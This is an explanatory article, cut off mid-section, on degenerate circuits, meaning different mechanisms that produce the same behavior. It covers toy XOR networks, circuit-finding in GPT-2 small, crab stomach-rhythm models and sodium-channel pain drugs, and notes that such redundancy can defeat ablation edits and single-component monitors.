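# Degenerate circuits and the search for a single mechanism behind model behavior

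## What does it mean for a circuit to be degenerate?

Degeneracy is the ability of structurally different parts, or of the same parts with different settings, to produce the same behavior. Biologists have long used the word in this sense for genes, immune systems and brains. More recently, researchers have reported similar cases in artificial neural networks, such as separately trained networks that do the same job by different means and single networks with more than one route to the same answer.

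In both fields, a circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce some behavior, and much research tries to find the single circuit behind a given behavior. Degeneracy would make that search harder than it looks. It would also make it harder to remove an unwanted behavior from a model, because if two routes can produce the behavior, it survives the loss of one. Researchers don't yet know how degenerate trained networks are, and some of the degeneracy they report may come from their search methods.

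### The parts of a network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made up of small units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function. With a threshold function, the unit outputs 1 if the sum is above a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. The weights and thresholds are the network's *parameters*. Training sets them, and after that they stay the same for every input. The units' outputs on a particular input are the *activations*, which change from one input to the next.

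One example small enough to check by hand is a network that takes two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No single threshold unit can compute this function. Two hidden units (units between the input and the output) feeding one output unit can, and there is more than one way to wire them.

Network A computes (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). Both of its hidden units add a and b. One fires when the sum is above 0.5, which makes it an OR, and the other when the sum is above 1.5, which makes it an AND. The output unit subtracts the AND unit's activation from the OR unit's and fires when the difference is above 0.5.

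Network B computes (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). One hidden unit fires when a − b is above 0.5, and the other fires when b − a is above 0.5. The output unit adds their outputs and fires when the sum is above 0.5.

Both networks are right on all four possible inputs, and nobody who saw only inputs and outputs could tell which was which.

Language models do the same sort of arithmetic on a much larger scale. Most are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass it through a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer reads from the stream and adds something back to it. *Attention heads* move information between positions. For the last word of a sentence, for example, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier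 position, then copies information from the heavily weighted ones into the stream at the last word. *MLP blocks* (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time and contain hidden units much like those of A and B, usually with a smoother function in place of the threshold. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token.

If x is the stream that enters an attention layer with twelve heads, the stream that leaves it is

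$$x + h_1(x) + h_2(x) + \dots + h_{12}(x).$$

Each head's output is one term in a sum. Removing it leaves the other terms for later layers to use, and the design allows two quite different heads to add much the same thing.

### How researchers find a circuit and test it

Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies circuits, starts from the idea that training produces parameters that implement algorithms, with different parts of the network carrying out different steps (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A *component* is any part a researcher can intervene on, such as a neuron, a head or an MLP block, and an *edge* carries one component's output to another. A *circuit* is a subset of components and edges that reproduces the model's behavior on a chosen task.

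The task that comes up most often is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit behind this in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model is tiny by current standards, but it scored the right name above the wrong one on more than 99% of 100,000 test sentences. The margin between the two scores, called the *logit difference*, averaged 3.56 logits. It is the usual measure of performance on IOI.

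Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds all the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs what remains. They traced this to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use that signal to steer the "name mover" heads away from "John", and these then copy "Mary" to the output.

The crudest way to test this is *ablation*, which removes a component's contribution. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, possibly because later parts of the model rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant, and zero is an arbitrary substitute for it. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name belongs in that position, but not which name occurred twice.

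In *patching*, a more delicate method, the researcher runs the model on one input and replaces a component's activation with its activation on another chosen input. If the answer changes, the component was carrying something that differs between the two inputs. Wang and colleagues narrowed this to *path patching*, which changes only what a component sends along chosen routes. This separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effects through other heads. When they patched each head's direct route to the output, only a few heads in the last layers mattered much, and two of those made the right answer less likely.

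Both tools work on the toy networks. Set one hidden unit in each to zero and this happens:

| a | b | Right answer | A and B, intact | A without its OR unit | B without its "a AND NOT b" unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks behave identically when intact, but when damaged, A errs on two inputs and B on one. Patching also distinguishes them. If we run each network on a = 0, b = 0 but give its first hidden unit the activation it has on a = 0, b = 1, A's output flips to 1 while B's stays at 0.

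The kind of ablation matters even in a network this small. A's OR unit is on for three of the four inputs, so its average activation is 0.75. If the experimenter holds it at 0.75 instead of zero, A gets both of those inputs right but gets a = 0, b = 0 wrong. A needs its OR unit under either ablation, but which inputs it needs the unit for depends on the value the experimenter substitutes.

After finding the parts that matter, researchers need to check that the proposed circuit is enough to perform the task. The standard test is *faithfulness*, in which they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the remainder matches the full model on the task. Wang and colleagues added that a circuit should be *complete*, containing every part the model uses for the task, and *minimal*, containing no part irrelevant to it. Their own circuit did better on these tests than a naive alternative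 but still failed the hardest ones.

In a degenerate network, a circuit can be faithful and minimal but incomplete. For example, a network C could contain A and B side by side, plus a final unit that fires if either of them does. Ablating all of B's units leaves a circuit that is perfectly faithful, and also minimal, since A needs each of its units. But this circuit is incomplete because it leaves out B, which is half of the mechanism. A's units and the final unit are called a *sufficient set* because they can produce the behavior without the rest of the network. None of A's units is a *necessary component* for outputting a 1 when 1 is correct, because B supplies it anyway.

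Ablating parts one at a time can therefore be misleading. Wang and colleagues knocked out each MLP block in GPT-2 small separately and found that the model still did IOI well, except when they knocked out the one in the first layer. When they knocked out all the later blocks together, the model could no longer do the task. The later blocks may be able to replace one another, or many small losses may add up. Either way, a researcher who had only knocked out single blocks would have concluded that the later ones hardly mattered.

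### Degeneracy and redundancy

Biologists use the definition from Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally's *Degeneracy and Complexity in Biological Systems* (2001), in which degeneracy is the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or produce the same result. Chervyakov, Sinitsyn and Piradov (2016) note in *Variability of Neuronal Responses* that this differs from redundancy, in which *identical* elements perform the same function. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, illustrates the difference by comparing a boat with two engines, which is redundant, to a boat with sails and oars, which is degenerate.

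The classic example is the genetic code. Cells read genes in triplets of chemical letters, and most amino acids have several triplets that code for them. Leucine has six, including UUA and CUC, and either one puts a leucine in the protein. But if the middle letter of each changes to A, CUC becomes CAC, which codes for a different amino acid, histidine. UUA becomes UAA, a stop signal that ends the protein there. The two triplets are interchangeable until the mutation, much as A and B are until somebody deletes a unit.

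Redundant circuits respond to damage differently from degenerate ones. If network A had a second copy of its OR unit, and the weight on its AND unit were doubled to keep the balance, removing either OR unit would cause no errors. An engineer can predict the effect of losing one of several identical parts by counting the spares, but with degenerate parts the engineer has to know how each one works.

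Degeneracy in living brains can occur at several levels. Chervyakov and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In *parametric* degeneracy, different combinations of physical settings give similar neural activity. In *dynamical* degeneracy, different activity gives the same behavior. In *structural* degeneracy, different groups of neurons do the same job. Their example of dynamical degeneracy is birdsong. A nucleus that controls the vocal muscles goes through a sequence of firing states without repeating any during one stretch of song, yet parts of the song sound alike, so different firing patterns must be producing similar sounds.

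Two years before the definition, Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman had tried to put a number on degeneracy in *Measures of Degeneracy and Redundancy in Biological Networks* (1999). The measure rests on mutual information, which is the amount, in bits, that knowing one thing tells about another. An experimenter injects random noise into some subset of a system's elements and measures how much information that subset then shares with the system's output. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, write the formula as

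$$D(X;O)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\left\langle MI^{P}(X_j^{k};O)\right\rangle-\frac{k}{n}\,MI^{P}(X;O)\right].$$

X is the system of n elements, O is its output, and X with the indices j and k is the j-th subset of k elements. The P marks information measured under noise, and the angle brackets average over all subsets of one size. If every element contributed separately, a tenth of the elements would carry about a tenth of the information, and D would be zero. D is positive when small groups of elements carry more than a proportional share of the information.

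Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, give a second form of it, which pairs each subset with the elements left outside. The two forms agree so long as one averages over the subsets of each size. The companion measure, for redundancy, adds up the information that each element carries alone and subtracts what the whole system carries:

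$$R(X;O)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}MI^{P}(X_j^{1};O)-MI^{P}(X;O).$$

Suppose that two elements each share 0.8 bits with the output when tested alone, and that the pair shares 1 bit. Then R is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and D is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With only two elements, D is always exactly half of R, so the two measures can vary independently only in a larger system. Neither formula measures how different the elements are in structure, which is central to the verbal definition, so a high D is at best a sign that overlapping parts exist and are worth examining.

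The measure also has practical problems. Kocaoglu and Alexander applied it to simulated gene networks of ten nodes and at first found that cutting connections raised the score, because an isolated node has constant activity, which the formula treats the same as robust activity. The effect disappeared once they let every node occasionally flip at random. Network size is a more serious problem. A network of 100 on-off nodes has 2 to the power of 100 possible states, far too many to sample, and Kocaoglu and Alexander call the calculation unfeasible even for moderately sized networks. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so for language models the only available methods are ablation and patching.

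### Four claims that sound alike

People use "there are many solutions" to mean at least four different things. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can easily be true when another is false.

The weakest claim is that different parameters can give the same function. This is nearly always true and often uninteresting. For example, raising the threshold of A's OR unit from 0.5 to 0.7, or doubling every weight and threshold in the network, changes the parameters but not what any unit does. The claim is more surprising in animals, as with the stomach rhythm of crabs and lobsters, because the parameters there are physical properties that researchers had hoped to measure once and for all.

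A stronger claim is that separately trained networks use different mechanisms, where a *mechanism* is the causal process that produces the behavior. A number called the *random seed* determines a network's random initial weights and the random order of its training data, so training might end at A with one seed and at B with another. To show that two networks use different mechanisms, one has to show that they respond differently to the same intervention, as A and B do in the table, because different weights alone are not enough evidence.

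If that happens, averaging over networks becomes risky. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, illustrates this problem in neuroscience with an imprecise machine for taking the square root of 4. The machine returns values near 2 half of the time and near −2 the other half, so a scientist who averages them gets roughly 0, which is not a square root of 4. Likewise, in a batch of networks that is half A and half B, deleting the first hidden unit causes 1.5 errors on average, which is not true of any single network in the batch.

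Another claim is that one network holds several sufficient circuits, as C does. Comparing training runs can't settle this claim, because it concerns a single set of parameters. A researcher has to find two sets of components in one model and show that each performs the task when the other is disabled. Researchers often measure how distinct two such circuits are by their *overlap*, the number of edges they share divided by the total number of distinct edges in the two. The two halves of C have zero overlap. Partial overlap, in real models, is harder to interpret, because two circuits that share half their edges might be two mechanisms, or one mechanism that two searches traced imperfectly.

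Last, one circuit may admit several descriptions. Network A can be described as computing an OR and an AND, then subtracting the AND from the OR. It can equally be described as a counter, in which one hidden unit is active when at least one input is on, the other is active when at least two are, and the output is active when the count is exactly one. Both descriptions fit the same weights and predict the same activations on every input, so no ablation or patch could favor one over the other. This is a failure of *identifiability*, the property that the available evidence admits only one explanation, but both descriptions refer to a single mechanism, so there is only one thing to ablate.

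The easiest mistake with a real model is to confuse these last two, because nobody has the wiring diagram in advance. The choice of components makes this harder. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things, so the boundaries between heads in a circuit may not match the boundaries between the model's mechanisms. Two lists of heads could then look like rival circuits only because heads are poor units of description.

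### The single-mechanism assumption

Much circuit research rests on the assumption that a behavior in a model has one mechanism, and that a circuit which reproduces the behavior is that mechanism. A stronger version holds that all models trained on the same task share the mechanism. Researchers seldom state either version outright, but they imply it when, for example, they talk about carving a network "at its joints".

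In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object to the related idea of a One True Decomposition, a single correct way to divide a network into parts. They argue that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one, and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. That seems right about descriptions, but someone who accepts several descriptions of a network can still hold that a behavior has only one causal route. Assuming a single route is also a reasonable starting point. Wang and colleagues accounted for most of what GPT-2 small does on IOI with a modest set of heads and a three-line algorithm, although they also found "backup" heads that take over the copying when the regular name movers are removed. Such compensation within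 a single run of the model, without retraining, is called *self-repair*.

Missing a second mechanism leaves an explanation incomplete, but it is a more serious problem for someone trying to remove a behavior. Sharkey and colleagues list, among the field's aims, modifying a model's internal mechanisms to change what it does and monitoring models for signs of dangerous cognition. Ablating a necessary component ends a behavior that has only one mechanism, and a monitor on that component will catch the behavior every time. If there are several mechanisms, the edit may leave the behavior in place and the monitor may miss it. Having several descriptions of the same mechanism does not cause this problem, because people who think of network A as a counter and people who think of it as a piece of logic will disable it by cutting the same unit.

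Suppose the unwanted behavior is outputting 1 when exactly one input is on, and an engineer has learned from network A that deleting the first hidden unit stops it completely. In B, the same edit stops the behavior when only a is on, but not when only b is on. In C, deleting the OR unit changes nothing on any input, so the engineer may well conclude that the unit had no part in the behavior. B is probably the most dangerous case, because the edit would pass a test that used only a = 1, b = 0.

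## What did neuroscientists find when they looked for one circuit per behavior?

Neuroscientists have tested the single-circuit idea most thoroughly in crabs and lobsters. A small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drives their stomach muscles, and one of its rhythms, the *pyloric rhythm*, runs for the animal's whole life. Researchers found that one wiring diagram could produce this rhythm with many different settings, but they disagreed about how much of that variety real animals use.

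### A rhythm with three beats

The pyloric rhythm has three beats, each a burst of *spikes*, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. A pacemaker group fires first. It consists of one anterior burster neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, joined by direct electrical connections. The lateral pyloric (LP) neuron fires next, followed by the five to eight pyloric (PY) neurons. In a lobster, the cycle takes about a second and a half.

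The chemical synapses between these cells are all inhibitory, so a burst in one cell silences the cells it connects to. LP and PY fire because they rebound when the inhibition stops, and LP rebounds sooner than PY.

The pyloric rhythm is an unusually clean test case. The same cells appear in every animal, physiologists worked out long ago which of them connect to which, and a recording shows the order and timing of the bursts. Someone who studies indirect object identification in GPT-2 small first has to decide which heads belong to the circuit. Researchers studying the pyloric rhythm had mostly settled which cells belong to it, so they could ask how precisely an animal has to set the strengths of the parts.

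Those strengths are *conductances*, which measure how easily electric current passes through a cell's membrane. *Intrinsic* conductances depend on how many sodium, potassium, calcium and other channels a cell has. *Synaptic* conductances determine how strongly one cell acts on another.

### Twenty million versions of one network

In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated the circuit with every combination of settings from a large grid. They simplified the circuit to three model cells: one for the whole pacemaker group, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons. They picked five pacemakers, five LPs and six PYs from an earlier database of almost 1.7 million model neurons, choosing ones that behaved like the real cells do in isolation.

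Seven synapses connected the cells. Each could be absent, or have one of several strengths up to 100 nanosiemens, which is enough to hold the receiving cell near a fixed voltage for as long as the input lasts. Four of the synapses had five possible strengths, and the three onto PY had six. The number of combinations was therefore

$$(5\times5\times6)\times(5^4\times6^3)=150\times135{,}000=20{,}250{,}000.$$

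Prinz and colleagues sorted the simulated networks in two steps. They first kept those that fired in the right order, with the pacemaker stopping before LP started, LP starting before PY started, and LP stopping before PY stopped. About 20% of the networks (4,047,375) passed. They then compared these networks with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measurements, such as the length of the cycle, the length of each burst and the point in the cycle at which each cell starts to fire. A network had to fall within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on all 15. That left 452,516 networks, or 2.2% of the total.

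The surviving networks had very little in common. All 150 combinations of cells appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to maximum strength. Two networks with nearly identical rhythms differed by at least a factor of three in every conductance that Prinz and colleagues compared.

The criteria allowed cycles anywhere from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds, so Prinz and colleagues checked whether the synapses would still vary as much under stricter ones. They chose one fast, one medium and one slow network and kept only the networks within 10% of the chosen one on every measurement, which gave groups of 534, 633 and 207 networks. Most synapses still covered the full range of strengths within each group. The groups did use different pacemaker cells, so the pacemaker seems to largely determine the speed. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level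 properties?* later found something similar with a different kind of model. Its simulated pyloric circuits had closely matched timing, but seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

This is mainly degeneracy of settings, because the networks all have the same three cells and the same seven possible connections. But the distinction between different settings and different circuits isn't sharp here, because a synapse with a strength of zero is a missing connection. Some of the working networks therefore lacked connections that others had.

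### Why an average of working cells can fail

To simulate a neuron, modelers usually measure each conductance in several animals and use the averages. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, showed that the resulting model can behave unlike any of the neurons averaged. They gave 2,000 model neurons random values for five conductances and found 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. When they built a neuron with the average conductances of those 164, it fired three spikes per burst.

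To fire a second spike, a cell needs enough sodium conductance to produce it and enough of a certain potassium conductance to reset the cell after the first. A cell that is short of either one fires only once. On a plot of sodium against potassium conductance, the one-spike cells therefore form an L, with one arm along each axis. Their average lies between the arms, where cells have enough of both.

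The arithmetic is easier to see with an invented cell that works only when the product of two conductances, x and y, is close to 16:

| Cell | x | y | x × y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Third | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Average of the three | 7 | 7 | 49 |

All three cells work, but their average has a product three times too large because the solutions lie on a curve. If x and y had to add up to 17 instead, the solutions would lie on a straight line, and the average of any of them would work too.

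The answers from Bernard's square-root machine fall near 2 and −2, so a scientist could notice that there are two groups. But the 164 neurons form one bent cloud, and a histogram of either conductance alone has a single peak, so there are no separate groups to notice. Staying close to the average doesn't help much either. When Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more neurons from within one standard deviation of the average, only 28% fired one spike per burst.

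In the same study, averaging did work for neurons that fired two or more spikes per burst. But researchers can't tell from the averages and spreads alone whether averaging will work. They have to measure several conductances in the same cell, which is technically hard.

### How much real animals differ

Golowasch and colleagues also measured real neurons, recording three potassium conductances in the same identified cell in each of 22 crabs. The highest values of the three conductances were 3.1, 4.0 and 2.9 times the lowest. Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, puts the range at two- to sixfold for any single parameter, based on her laboratory's later measurements of conductances and ion channel gene activity. Some of that spread must be measurement error, but errors large enough to explain all of it would be surprising in such a well-practiced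 preparation.

The length of the rhythm's cycle also varies between animals. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, which analyzes recordings of the pyloric circuit from wild-caught crabs, cites earlier work in which it differed two- to threefold between lobsters at the same temperature. The proportions of the cycle vary much less. LP and PY start at nearly the same fraction of the cycle in every animal, and each cell fires for a similar share of it. Strictly speaking, an animal with a cycle twice as long as another's is behaving differently, but when researchers say that these animals produce the same behavior from different parts, they are referring to the proportions.

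### Heating the crab

As with networks A and B, we have to intervene to tell different mechanisms from different settings of the same mechanism. Heat is a convenient intervention in crabs because it affects every channel in the circuit at once and wild crabs have to cope with it.

Heat could easily disrupt the rhythm. A process's Q10 is the factor by which it speeds up when the temperature rises by 10°C, and many biological processes have a Q10 between 1.5 and 4. Between 7°C and 23°C, a process with a Q10 of 1.5 becomes about 1.9 times as fast, while one with a Q10 of 4 becomes about 9 times as fast. Channels whose opening and closing must be coordinated could therefore end up badly out of sync.

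Marder reports that in virtually all crabs, whatever their conductances, the rhythm speeds up as the temperature rises from 7°C to 23°C but keeps its three beats and their proportions. At higher temperatures it becomes irregular and then breaks down, and how it does so differs from animal to animal. Marder would expect this if the animals have different underlying conductances.

The breakdowns show that circuits that look alike at 11°C, the laboratory's usual temperature, still differ. They are less useful for judging how large the differences are, because a system close to failure can magnify small ones. An animal's history also affects how well its circuit tolerates heat. Crabs recorded in 2006, 2012, 2016 and 2021 all looked normal at 11°C. By 31°C, the crabs from 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity, while those from 2012 and 2021, when the ocean was warmer, still had a robust rhythm.

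A simulation avoids this problem because the researcher knows every setting. In *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) simulated a circuit of two neurons that take turns firing because each inhibits the other. Similar pairs help produce breathing and walking. Their 750 random model neurons could form 281,625 pairs, and about half of these, 137,028, produced a proper rhythm at some combination of synaptic strengths. The researchers studied 7,690 of the resulting circuits in detail, and in all of them the two cells fired almost exactly half a cycle apart.

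Onasch and Gjorgjieva then raised or lowered one conductance in 15 steps and measured how close the timing stayed to its original value. The average over the steps gave each circuit a stability score, θ, for that change. Circuits with nearly the same timing beforehand got very different scores. But there was order in the differences. A few conductances could often predict how a circuit would respond to a particular change, even without knowledge of the rest. They could also estimate the effect of changing two conductances together from the effects of changing each alone, with the formula

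$$\theta_{1,2}\approx(\alpha\theta_1+\beta\theta_2)^{\gamma},$$

where α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the simulations. The exponent allows for the fact that the two effects don't simply add up.

Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, varied three conductances in a model neuron and raised the potassium concentration around it, as happens during epileptic seizures. At any fixed concentration, the conductance settings that gave the same pattern of activity lay close together. As potassium rose, some versions of the neuron that had behaved identically switched to different patterns. Others went through the same sequence of patterns but switched at different concentrations. A test at one concentration would not have revealed these differences.

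### Which settings matter most?

*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (Fournier, Alonso and Marder, 2025) examines which differences can stay hidden and which cause a breakdown. It compares intrinsic and synaptic conductances in 100 models of the pyloric circuit, each with 27 intrinsic and seven synaptic conductances. A search algorithm found each model's values separately, so the models produced similar rhythms with widely different values. When Fournier and colleagues plotted the conductance values in two dimensions, the values formed clusters, but the rhythms did not. This may mean that there are several families of solutions, although the plotting method can exaggerate clusters.

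For each model, they multiplied all the conductances of one kind by random factors, a thousand times for each size of change, and counted how often the rhythm persisted. The models tolerated different amounts of change, but in all of them the rhythm was more sensitive to changes in the intrinsic conductances than to changes in the synapses.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because one test disturbed 27 numbers at once and the other only seven. A second analysis avoids this problem for two of the models by varying only two conductances at a time. The rhythm survived in 49% to 61% of the range tested when the pair was a cell's sodium and main potassium conductance, and in 62% to 94% for pairs of synapses. The gap remains, though those two intrinsic conductances are also the largest in the cell. Fournier and colleagues point out that all the synapses in this circuit are inhibitory, and that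 strengthening an inhibitory synapse has less and less effect. A mostly excitatory circuit might give the opposite result.

### Do the models describe real lobsters?

Much of this evidence comes from Marder's laboratory and its former members. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, who worked on the same animal, disputed in *Models wagging the dog* (2007) that anyone had shown that nervous systems with completely different configurations can behave the same. They questioned whether a database of simulations was the right tool for studying this, and concluded that the question remained open. They had a point, because a working model shows that a combination of settings is possible but doesn't show that any lobster has it.

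Prinz and colleagues called their models semi-realistic and noted that a real circuit also has to work under the influence of various neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the properties of neurons and synapses. Many of the 452,516 networks might not work under those conditions.

The critics' best evidence was an experiment in *Consistent Dynamics Suggests Tight Regulation of Biophysical Parameters* (2006). Szűcs and Selverston reasoned that if every lobster balances its conductances in its own way, removing one should upset each animal's balance differently. They used a drug to block the A-current, a potassium current that delays the start of a burst. In 12 preparations, the rhythm sped up by 53% on average, with a standard deviation of only 11 percentage points. The bursts of the PD neurons also consistently changed from a gradual start to a steep one. Drugs that blocked either of the two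 kinds of chemical synapse had consistent effects too. None of the three drugs significantly increased the differences between animals, and Szűcs and Selverston concluded that lobsters regulate these parameters tightly.

This is a better test of the hypothesis than more simulations would be, and it does count against the most extreme version, in which almost any settings would work. But it doesn't prove that the settings are the same. The experiments covered 6 to 21 neurons of each type, so moderate differences could have gone unnoticed. More importantly, direct measurements show that conductances vary severalfold, as Szűcs and Selverston acknowledge. A consistent response is compatible with that variation. Crabs respond consistently to heat up to 23°C and differ only above it, and Onasch and Gjorgjieva found changes that many different circuits reacted to similarly.

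Two years later, some of the critics took a middle position in *Probing the Dynamics of Identified Neurons with a Data-Driven Modeling Approach* (Nowotny, Levi and Selverston, 2008). They isolated LP neurons in six lobsters from the rest of their circuits, and the neurons fired at rates that differed about threefold. But when they injected steadily increasing current, all six neurons went through much the same sequence, from short regular bursts to longer irregular ones and then continuous firing. In the model neuron built from these data, some parameters had to be almost exactly right while others could take nearly any value. The neurons also varied more in isolation than they do inside the circuit, which fits rather well with Prinz and colleagues' suggestion that animals may regulate the output of the whole network more tightly than the properties of each part.

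### The leech's heartbeat

In the leech, a group of interneurons (neurons that connect to other neurons) rhythmically inhibits the heart's motor neurons, and this rhythm determines when the motor neurons fire. In *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* (2019), Günay, Doloc-Mihu and colleagues used unusually complete recordings from six leeches. For each animal, they knew which spikes reached the motor neurons, how strong the synapses were and which spikes came out. They didn't have the motor neurons' intrinsic conductances, so they fed the recorded spikes into a model and searched for conductance values that reproduced each leech's output.

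The researchers first fixed the synapses at the average strengths measured in each leech and varied the intrinsic conductances and the electrical coupling between motor neurons. Good solutions were hard to find, and the ones they found failed with another leech's input. When they let the synaptic strengths vary within the measurement error, solutions became much easier to find, and the same motor neurons worked well for other leeches when given those animals' synapses. Changing the intrinsic conductances could not make up for the wrong pattern of synaptic strengths.

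Günay and colleagues concluded that the synapses must differ between leeches but the intrinsic conductances need not. Whether the intrinsic conductances do differ is unknown, since nobody measured them in these animals. The differences in the synapses also aren't straightforward evidence for degeneracy. Each leech has its own timing, which *Output variability across animals and levels in a motor system* reports from the interneurons to the muscle. If different synapses produce different timing, they are an ordinary cause of that variation rather than an example of degeneracy.

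Fournier and colleagues found the intrinsic conductances more critical, but they addressed a different question from the leech study, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. They counted a rhythm as intact if the cells burst in the right order without gross irregularities. In one of their examples, new synaptic strengths slowed the rhythm and slightly shifted the timing of the cells, and the rhythm still counted as intact. Günay and colleagues were trying to explain that kind of shift. The leech's motor neurons also receive their rhythm from other cells, whereas the pyloric circuit has to generate its own. Whether a setting is critical therefore depends on both the circuit and how precisely one defines the behavior.

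### Many solutions, but not any solution

The settings still mattered in the 2004 study, where nearly 98% of the networks failed the stricter test. The synapse from LP to PY had little room to vary, as it was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful networks. It is weak in real lobsters too. The pacemaker's fast synapse onto LP tended to be strong and its slow one weak, while its slow synapse onto PY tended to be strong. This lets LP recover first, which helps put the bursts in the right order. Experiments on lobsters had found the same arrangement.

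Parameters that vary widely may still constrain each other. In the invented cell, where x times y must be about 16, x can be anything from 1 to 16, but if x is 4, y must be about 4. Someone who measured x in one group of cells and y in another would miss this relationship. *Using Multi-Compartment Ensemble Modeling As an Investigative Tool* describes a real case, in which Hudson and Prinz found that two currents, I_h and I_A, were correlated across model neurons of the stomatogastric ganglion. The same correlation appeared in models of a cell type from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, but only when the channels for I_h were in the cell's branches as well as its body. The intrinsic conductances in the leech models also showed the same correlations from one animal to the next.

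Demanding tasks further reduce the number of combinations that work. Marder notes that random combinations of temperature sensitivities rarely give a neuron that keeps working as it warms up, so the crabs must have arrived at combinations that fit together. Saini and Narayanan (2025), in *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation*, simulated part of the hippocampus that turns similar inputs into clearly different outputs. They built 20,000 networks that differed only in the strengths of their synapses, and only 47 separated the inputs well.

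Saini and Narayanan deleted each of three types of interneuron in turn from those 47 networks, and the same deletion hurt performance much more in some networks than in others. Experimenters have long disagreed about which of these cell types matters for the task. If real brains vary as the models do, some experimenters may have reached opposite conclusions because the individual animals they studied differed.

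## Do treatments that block one ion channel work?

Pain drugs are the closest test in biology of whether removing one part can remove an unwanted behavior. Several companies have made drugs that block a single type of sodium channel in pain-sensing neurons. Drugs that target Nav1.7 have failed in trials, despite unusually strong genetic evidence for that target. A drug that targets another channel, Nav1.8, works against acute pain, and doctors now prescribe it.

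### Why Nav1.7 looked like the right target

A pain-sensing neuron, or *nociceptor*, signals damage by sending spikes toward the spinal cord. At rest, the inside of the cell is electrically negative compared with the outside. A painful stimulus makes the inside less negative, which opens sodium channels. Sodium ions then carry positive charge into the cell, which opens more sodium channels. Above a certain voltage, the *threshold*, this process sustains itself and the cell fires. The sodium channels then *inactivate*, or stop passing current for a while, and potassium ions flow out and bring the voltage back down.

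Nociceptors have several types of sodium channel, which open at different voltages. Nav1.7 opens near the threshold for firing, while Nav1.8 tends to open above it. On the usual account, Nav1.7 therefore starts the spike and Nav1.8 drives its rise, so a nociceptor without Nav1.7 should not be able to fire.

The genetics seemed to confirm this. People with loss-of-function mutations in the gene for Nav1.7 feel no pain, and gain-of-function mutations cause painful nerve disorders. The loss-of-function mutations looked like a natural ablation experiment with a very clear result. *Nav1.8 and Chronic Pain* (Xie, 2025) reports that several selective Nav1.7 blockers worked in laboratory animals, but none has passed clinical trials.

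### The same firing from different channels

One possible reason is that nociceptors don't always need Nav1.7. In *Similar excitability through different sodium channels* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2024), researchers tested mouse nociceptors either within eight hours or after four to seven days in culture. Most neurons in both groups fired repeatedly when the researchers injected current, and both groups needed about the same amount of current to start firing.

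The researchers then added tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks Nav1.7 and Nav1.3 but not Nav1.8. The fresh neurons kept firing repeatedly, but 22 of the 23 older ones now fired only briefly at the start of the stimulus.

Tests with more selective drugs showed which channels were responsible. Blocking Nav1.8 stopped repeated firing in 7 of 8 fresh neurons but had very little effect on older ones. Blocking Nav1.7 had very little effect on fresh neurons but stopped repeated firing in many older ones. Blocking Nav1.3 also stopped repeated firing in many older neurons, so the older neurons needed both Nav1.7 and Nav1.3. In a computer model of these cells, however, more of either channel could make up for the absence of the other, so whether a cell needs a channel depends on how much it has of the others.

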